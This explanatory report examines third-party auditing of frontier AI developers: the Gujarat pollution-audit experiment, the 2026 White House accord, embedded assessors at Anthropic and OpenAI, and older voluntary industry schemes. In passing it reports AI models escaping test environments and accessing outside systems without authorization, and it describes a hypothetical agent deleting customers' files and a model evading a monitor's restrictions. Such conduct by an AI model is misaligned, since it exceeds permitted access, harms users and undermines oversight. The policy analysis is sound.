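Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for a package of four changes:

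- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

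The other plants kept the old system. Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors, to compare honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, but the backchecks found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the backchecks found only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

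The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the new one. The drop in false reports was therefore not due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group make the overall effect look larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect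 shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its utilities cut off in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was just above the limit.

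Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They could not tell how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The changes probably also reinforced one another. Without backchecks, auditors could have taken the higher fee without reporting more accurately, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still have won them clients.

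### How much of this applies to AI?

The most relevant result for AI is the comparison of the same audit firms under two systems. It shows that certified professionals can report honestly to one client and dishonestly to another, depending on who hires them and whether anyone checks. AI assessors might be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, since many work for nonprofits and nobody has shown that they falsify results. But an AI company should not be trusted merely because it has an outside auditor with good credentials.

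Backchecks would be harder to organize. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and the colleges measured the same substances in the same places with the same methods as the auditors. A second team could repeat a safety test on the same version of a model and compare the scores, but it could not measure a company's safety culture that way. Even two researchers who scored companies' White House commitments from public documents disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgments. Backchecks therefore seem most promising for the technical parts of an audit.

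Random assignment also works better with many auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms served the 473 plants. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and not many more organizations can examine them properly. An auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when getting to know a client takes a lot of work, and these would probably suit AI better than a new auditor every year.

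Having few auditors could help, since a well-known firm has a reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues consider this possibility but call recent American experience discouraging. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

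The biggest difference between Gujarat's audits and voluntary AI audits is the role of the state. Gujarat required plants to submit audits, and its regulator could shut plants down. An AI developer that volunteers for an audit can turn down an auditor it dislikes, and it may face no penalty for a bad report. The experiment gives good reason to distrust company-paid audits and to test alternatives, but it does not show that honest audits would make AI companies safer where nobody acts on the results.

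### What even a good audit cannot do

Confidentiality limits what the public learns from an audit. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, a company's board and senior executives get the full report. The company can publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair, but readers must trust the auditor about everything left out. An auditor with access to secrets could also leak them or carry them from one developer to another. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on the company's premises or divide the most sensitive material among themselves. Researchers have also tried technology that lets outsiders test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

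For the largest developers, the cost of an audit is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people to do it. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities*, so even a $600,000 audit would be less than 1% of that. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI.

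Auditors will therefore want AI to do some of the work, which raises a new problem of independence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that if an AI auditor uses the same underlying model as the system it checks, both are likely to miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). An auditor who uses the developer's own model to read its records should at least disclose this, and preferably repeat the work with another company's model.

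A deeper problem, which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, is that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI audits. Existing laws generally require companies to have a safety policy but put few demands on its content. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company fully followed its policy, even if the policy was too weak to prevent a disaster. Without common criteria, a company could also look for an auditor who would apply lenient ones, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to oversee auditors.

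Audit results go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, reviewing major events such as releases as they happen, and monitoring the behavior of public systems continuously. A certificate would lapse automatically after an important change. But there is no agreed definition of an important change, so a developer that updates its product every week could face either constant reviews or none.

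Finally, an audit can make people feel safer than they are. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap": the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. Auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was partly checking work it had helped to design. Brundage and colleagues also cite Wirecard, a German payments company that went bankrupt in 2020, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Investors in both companies had audited accounts to reassure them. An AI developer could likewise advertise a clean AAL-1 audit to customers who don't realize that the auditor mostly relied on what the company said.

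## Do the 2026 agreements with outside assessors amount to independent audits?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues identified only a few early examples of frontier AI auditing. By December, six companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let assessors work inside their organizations. None of these agreements yet amounts to a full independent audit. The closest is Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which gives outsiders deep access and the right to publish unfavorable findings.

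### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

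1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, both during training and after release. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
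4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

Suppose a model escapes its test environment, reaches the internet and logs in to a stranger's server. The first layer should detect this and stop it. If detection and containment took a week, the second layer should find out why. The external auditor could stage a similar escape to test whether the company would catch the next one, and the board committee would hear from everyone involved. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four similar cases, in which its Claude models accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

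The design resembles how a listed company oversees its accounts, with financial controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But financial auditors follow detailed rules on what to check and whom they may work for, and the accord has no equivalent. The accord's third layer is also fairly narrow, since a control can work as designed and still be too weak.

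The six signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Reports from December list SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, instead of xAI. Both names refer to the same signatory, because xAI is now part of SpaceX, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

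Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Even so, Microsoft does not seem to oppose outside scrutiny. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, supports independent assessment by qualified third parties and goes further than the accord by calling for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models.

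One of the companies that will be audited apparently wrote the terms. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg started thinking about the pact at a White House state dinner the week before, and Stan cites reports that Zuckerberg then drafted it. That doesn't make the terms bad, but a document drafted within days was unlikely to settle hard questions such as what makes an auditor independent.

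### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on some. The government calls the task force the Super Intelligence Force, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments from the White House statement.

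| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

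The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet all of its deadlines without a completed audit.

A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards, so the two could sign a contract without knowing which standards the auditor will apply. The auditor might then help write the standards and end up checking its own work. Managers could also choose the auditor before the board committee has met. In American listed companies, the law makes the board's audit committee responsible for hiring the auditor, so that managers don't pick the people who check them.

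The board committee may have little to review in January. If a company hires its auditor on December 31 and the committee meets on January 31, the auditor will have had 31 days, but even the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe can take a few months. At most companies, the first review will probably depend on information from the company's own staff.

The auditor's job is less clear than it was in September. The accord calls for an assessment of whether the company's controls work. Under the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring could mean watching the company's models all year, which would be more demanding than a single assessment, or testing a model every few months without looking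 at how the company is run.

### Who counts as an auditor?

The pact names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) observes, and doesn't explain how to recognize a good one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. She writes that the pact doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different rigor.

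A developer could truthfully announce that it had hired an external auditor by December 31 if it gave a team of specialists six months and access to all its unreleased models. It could say the same if it paid the consultancy that designed its controls to spend two weeks on its public chatbot. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the uncertainty, because evaluators often test a model without examining the company that made it.

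Desai has a commercial interest in this argument. Schellman, the firm that certified Workday's management of AI, sells accredited assessments of the kind she recommends, and *Fortune* discloses this above her article. Her description of the gap is still accurate, but her interest matters more for the remedies she proposes: minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts, independent review of assessors' work and, "where appropriate", accreditation. If the companies accepted only accredited firms, Schellman would gain an advantage over nonprofits such as METR, which have far more experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

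Desai writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals, such as accountants and certifiers, know how to examine governance and evidence. She adds that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess everything. A frontier audit therefore probably needs both, in one team or in two that work together.

Companies could adopt some of her other proposals before an accreditation system exists. Each company could announce who its auditor is, what other business the two have done together, and which systems the auditor will and won't examine. This would take almost no effort and would help outsiders distinguish a six-month examination from a two-week one.

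The companies may eventually define "independent" themselves, since they agreed in the accord to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. A July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prompted those talks. He proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that oversees American brokers under federal supervision. The companies have the technical knowledge to write good standards, but they also have a reason to write standards they already meet. Their definition would be more credible if someone else made the final decision on it.

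### The case for the accord

The administration mainly argues that the companies can be trusted to police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and no one announced a way to enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump also argued that the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into" them, and that agencies such as the FBI would catch people who use them for harm.

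The point about complexity is partly right, since few people outside the companies can examine a frontier model properly. But if that ruled out government inspectors, it would also count against the external auditors the accord relies on. The point about the FBI concerns criminals who misuse a model. The FBI offers little protection when a company's own controls fail and the model does something nobody asked for, which is the danger the accord singles out.

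A better argument is that a voluntary agreement can keep up with the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier report by a House task force. The December meeting gives this argument some support, because officials had obtained dates from all six companies only 65 days after the signing. The White House commitments of 2023, by contrast, came with no monitoring.

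The companies present the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he also stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Huang argued that innovation and safety don't conflict, because companies develop technology to make AI safer as well as more capable. Amodei was more guarded, saying that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". Rugaber and colleagues quote a line from the accord that it may make sense, over time, "to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

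In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected the whole approach, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

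Zuckerberg aims for public confidence, but none of the accord's four commitments requires anyone to tell the public what the external auditor found. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the board may well act on an alarming report. But customers and legislators would know only that an auditor had been hired, which is a poor reason for confidence.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

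Anthropic announced a much more specific arrangement on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company has given six METR staff members access similar to what its own employees have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so readers who see that "independent evaluators" examined an Anthropic model need to check which ones.

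A recent case at OpenAI illustrates the value of employee-like access. On the day of the White House meeting, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball writes that company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster model testing. An outsider who could read internal messages and talk to engineers might have discovered these problems in time.

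Anthropic compares the METR staff to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits their access, since both can observe an organization over a long period and follow up on things that seem odd, instead of relying on documents the company has prepared for a visit. But unlike bank examiners, METR is there at the company's invitation and has no government agency behind it that can order changes, so it can publish criticism but cannot stop a release.

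The right to publish without a veto is probably the agreement's most valuable term, but its value depends on what counts as a narrow redaction. Suppose METR's staff found that a monitoring system had missed 40% of a model's attempts to get around a restriction. If Anthropic removed only the technical description of the restriction, readers would still learn that the monitoring was unreliable, but if it removed the figure, they would not know whether to worry. METR could reduce this problem by stating whether it considers each redaction reasonable, as it did in an earlier review of a company's safety document.

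METR is more financially independent than most assessors. In the past it has taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. But it depends on Anthropic for access, and people who work alongside a company's staff for months can start to see things as the staff do. Bank regulators rotate their resident examiners partly for this reason, and METR could do the same.

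Having examiners inside a company also does not in itself amount to an audit. Six people in a company with thousands of employees could spend their time on whatever seems most worrying instead of working through a set list of claims. They might well uncover more serious problems this way, but if METR did not mention a subject, such as the protection of model weights, readers would not know whether it had checked and found nothing wrong or had never looked.

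### Four assessors at OpenAI

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements that divide the work among METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

One advantage of using four assessors is that they have different skills. Apollo Research, for example, is known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them, and Goodfire for studying how models work internally. OpenAI would also find it harder to discredit a finding that a second organization had reached separately.

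The disadvantage is that four good assessments can still leave something out. If one organization looks for deception, another examines the model's internal workings and none is responsible for examining how managers set release dates, all four could miss the kind of pressure that the *Times* described. An independent auditor who found signs of trouble could widen the scope. An assessor bound by an agreed scope might need the company's permission to do so, which would let the company decide whether it should be investigated further. Readers therefore need to compare the four scopes before they can judge how much of OpenAI anyone has examined.

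OpenAI's power to redact also looks broader than Anthropic's, at least as written. Almost everything an assessor learns inside a company is confidential in some sense, so how much OpenAI redacts will depend heavily on how strictly it interprets "confidential."

An assessor can presumably refuse a request to delay its report, but may find it hard to do so if it wants to be invited back. Some delays are justified, such as those that give engineers time to fix a security flaw before criminals can read about it. Others could make the report nearly useless. If OpenAI released a model in March and an assessor's warning about it came out in June, customers would have relied on the model for three months, and OpenAI might already have replaced it. A fixed maximum delay, with an exception for unfixed security flaws, would prevent most of these problems.

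The list of assessors shows how small the field is. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them, but its blind spots could affect what the public knows about both. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, announced in 2025 that Anthropic had invested in it, which gives it a financial tie to OpenAI's closest rival. There is no evidence that this tie has influenced Goodfire's work, and it might make Goodfire tougher on OpenAI. But Desai wants assessors to disclose this kind of relationship before they begin.

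### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026, is the weakest of these agreements. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, an article in The Next Web, reports that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

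The words "where appropriate" let a company decide that outside testing of a particular model is not appropriate. Even if a company always allowed outside testing, the tests would examine its models and not its own conduct. The alerts may be the most useful part, because an auditor at one company could look for a failure that another company had just reported. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call.

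### How close each one comes

The table applies four tests of an independent audit to the three agreements under which outsiders are supposed to examine all or a substantial part of a company.

| | White House accord | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Not defined | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Inside the company, within each agreed scope |
| **Independence** | The company hires the auditor, with no common rules on conflicts of interest | A nonprofit, present at the company's invitation | Four outside organizations, present at the company's invitation |
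| **Scope** | Whether the company's controls work | Broad access, but limited staff | Divided among the four |
| **Freedom to publish** | Reports go to a board committee, with no promise to the public | No veto, but narrow redactions | Independent publication, but redactions and requests for delay |

The access METR has under its arrangement could support an audit at the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, if METR also repeated some of Anthropic's own tests. The third level would require the authority to examine any system or decision, and a company can withhold that authority from assessors it has invited. The levels are a useful standard, but they aren't neutral, since three of the organizations judged here had staff among the paper's authors.

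OpenAI's agreements are harder to classify. Each of the four assessments could be rigorous enough for the second level in its own area without giving the same assurance about OpenAI as a whole.

No one can judge whether the accord will produce independent audits until the companies choose their auditors, because its terms would allow anything from a brief, friendly review to an examination more thorough than METR's. Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps satisfy it by naming assessors they already work with, since it accepts an "evaluator", though neither company's existing arrangement was designed to check the accord's controls one by one. The details to look for after December 31 are the auditor's name and fee, the systems it can examine, whether the company can dismiss it before it reports, and whether the public will see its conclusions.

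## Do voluntary assessments change what companies do?

Voluntary assessments have led some AI companies to disclose more, but there is little public evidence that they have made AI systems safer. Older schemes in the chemical and nuclear industries suggest that a voluntary scheme works when someone can measure how members perform and punish the worst of them.

### Four possible effects

Suppose outside testers report that a company's AI agent sometimes deletes customers' files without permission. The report could have four kinds of effect, and each can happen without the next.

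| Effect | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| More disclosure | The company publishes how often the agent deletes files | New documents, with details that outsiders can check |
| Changed policy | The company bans the release of any agent that does this more than once in 10,000 tasks | The old and new policies, and a release that the company held back under the new one |
| Changed system | Engineers make the agent ask before it deletes anything | The same testers repeat the test on the version customers use and see fewer deletions |
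| Less harm | Fewer customers lose files | Incident records, adjusted for how many people use the agent |

Even a clear improvement may have another cause. Developers replace their models often, and a new model might delete fewer files because it is more capable. To credit the testers, researchers would need a record of the company's decision or a comparison with similar faults that nobody had reported.

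The best evidence that voluntary assessments change what companies do is for disclosure. For example, companies' scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose after they responded to their drafts. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that his institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half of them had answered it, although there was little or no interest at first. But participation has stopped growing. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies had also answered the survey for the previous edition. The number of companies writing reports for the Transparency Index halved in 2025.

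### What companies do when outsiders find a fault

In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for changes to AI systems. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning that testers found what the developers' own safety policies would count as a possible safety hazard in a model or developer that the report identified. Of these, 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk.

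The team then searched for each company's response. It counted a mitigation only if it was specific and proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company documented it publicly and explicitly credited the outside finding. For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, it found no such response. Policymakers took up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action.

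The 86% figure may include findings that companies acted on, because a company would count as not responding if it fixed a fault quietly or announced a fix without saying who had found the problem. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since crediting an outsider confirms that the fault was real and may help people who want to sue. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. Public evidence can't rule that out, nor can it show whether the 25 documented responses worked or whether the companies would have made the same changes anyway.

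The study also covers only published findings. When testers test a model confidentially before its release, as the US government's testers do, the company can fix a fault before the public hears of it. Companies may respond most in these cases.

The result still shows a serious weakness in current practice, because a customer who reads about a dangerous fault usually can't find out whether it has been fixed. The Belfer team compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes. Developers could easily do some of this voluntarily, for example by answering each serious finding in writing and letting the original testers repeat their test.

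### The promises that companies weakened

In July 2026, news outlets reported that leading AI companies had retreated from their safety commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) attributed the finding to a third-party review, the summer edition of the AI Safety Index, whose expert panel had read the companies' latest safety policies. The main change was to promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards.

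| Company | Policy and date | What changed, according to the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | A commitment to pause unilaterally became a commitment to consider pausing, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | The company may adjust its requirements in light of what competitors do |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | The pause commitments in earlier versions no longer have any real force |
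| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | The company retreated from its pause commitments |

OpenAI's change was more than a year old when the story appeared, so the companies did not all retreat at once.

Anthropic has explained its decision in the most detail, giving three reasons when it introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February (Anthropic, 2026). Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness first. And one company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone. An executive also told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

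In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund compare the old and new texts of the company's policy. They explain that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped the language that implied a pause. It also turned a future requirement to protect model weights from hostile states into a recommendation for the whole industry. In return, it promised a public list of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund also found that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent ones.

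The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about these limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they also argue that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that it could have made cheaper promises on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff. Stuart Russell, who sat on the Index's panel, was much harsher, telling the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems even when this is "demonstrably unsafe".

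These changes show that a scorecard can do little to hold a company to a promise. Anthropic gave up its best-known commitment between two editions of the Index and received an overall grade of C+ in both. Companies can also revise a policy faster than assessors can check it. Anthropic's (2026) online version history lists four further versions by July 8, less than five months after version 3.0.

Yet Anthropic has since paused twice without having firmly promised to do so. On September 1, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had stopped some training after its Claude models took unauthorized actions. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the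 release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay is six weeks, but Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The first pause followed an incident, not an assessment. The second came amid growing criticism from people who work on AI safety (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so outside pressure may have played a part. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This is some evidence that investors don't always punish a company for slowing down, although a six-week pause is a small sacrifice compared with an open-ended one.

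### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The AI schemes are only a few years old. A much longer record comes from Responsible Care, a program that the main American chemical trade association started in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies.

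Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included six codes with more than 100 management practices. Like the NIST AI RMF, the codes let companies choose their own targets. They required companies to set goals for reducing pollution but did not specify how large the reductions should be. Each company assessed itself every year and its chief executive signed the result, which did not need outside verification. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled any for failing to meet the requirements.

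*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members became cleaner than other chemical companies. This was possible because the US government makes factories report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. For each type of factory in each year, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit, then measured how far each one was above or below that level, so that large factories did not look bad merely for being large.

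Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period, but the faster improvement after 1990 came from companies outside the program, while members improved no faster than they had before it began.

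King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that members did worse. In a stricter analysis meant to remove lasting differences between companies, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. But that analysis could use only companies that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about the founding members. Members might also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The safer conclusion is that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than non-members.

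The program later became stricter. When The Duke Chronicle covered the research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. Nick Basta, in the trade publication *Chemical Processing*, called the new compulsory compliance and auditing "remarkable". *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article by King, reports that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in the reform. If so, an independent study of results did more to change the program than years of self-assessment had. The 2000 study covers only the years up to 1996, so it can't show whether the audited version works better.

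### The Global Network Initiative

Outside assessors have reviewed some of the companies that now build frontier AI under another voluntary scheme, the Global Network Initiative (GNI). GNI brings technology companies together with human rights groups, investors and academics. Its members promise to protect free expression and privacy when governments demand that they remove content or hand over users' data.

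An outside assessor examines each company every two to three years, according to the *Assessment Toolkit* (2025) of the Global Network Initiative (GNI). The assessors are usually law or accounting firms. They read internal documents, interview staff and study particular cases, such as how the company handled one government's request for data. They then send a confidential report to GNI's board, which includes outside groups as well as companies. To protect the assessors' independence, GNI bars them from taking a job with the company, or doing other GNI-related work for it, for 12 months after the assessment, according to its *Assessment FAQ*.

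Assessors for the Global Network Initiative (GNI) get far more access to companies than the people who compile AI scorecards. In the 2021/2022 round, which covered 11 companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft, they read thousands of pages, conducted 114 interviews and reviewed 88 cases, according to *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). But GNI's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledges that those three companies limited what assessors could see, partly by claiming that communications with their lawyers were privileged.

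The test is also easy to pass. In 2016 the board found all five companies it had assessed (Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo) compliant with its principles. The Global Network Initiative (2016) explained that compliance meant a company was making good-faith efforts to implement the principles and to improve over time. A company could meet that standard and still hand over data it should have protected. When every company passes, the public also can't use the result to tell which companies are doing better.

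GNI's assessments probably have some effect inside companies. Matt Perault, then a policy director at Facebook, wrote that the company had shared its findings with senior executives and with the teams that answer government requests. The board can also recommend that a company change how it applies the principles, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles*. But the public gets only a high-level summary, according to *Starting from the top* by the digital rights group Access Now, so it can't follow what happens next. Access Now also points out that the assessors see only parts of each company.

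Facebook's case shows the limits of a narrow assessment. Its 2016 GNI assessment covered late 2013 to September 2015. During that time, an app on Facebook collected data on tens of millions of people, and the data ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. GNI's assessors had no particular reason to look at this, since no government had asked for the data. But a Facebook user who read that the company complied with a set of privacy principles could easily have misunderstood what the assessment covered.

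### A scheme that seems to have worked

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His detailed study covers one industry and has no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the emissions data on chemical companies. But it plausibly explains why the two programs turned out differently.

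| | Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | GNI | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses** | The company itself | An outside firm, then a mixed board | The industry body, with a government regulator behind it |
| **What follows a bad result** | Offers of help, and in theory expulsion | Recommendations from the board | Possible referral to the regulator |
| **Evidence on conduct** | Members improved no faster than non-members | Assessors' findings, with no comparison group | A case study that credits it with lower accident risk |

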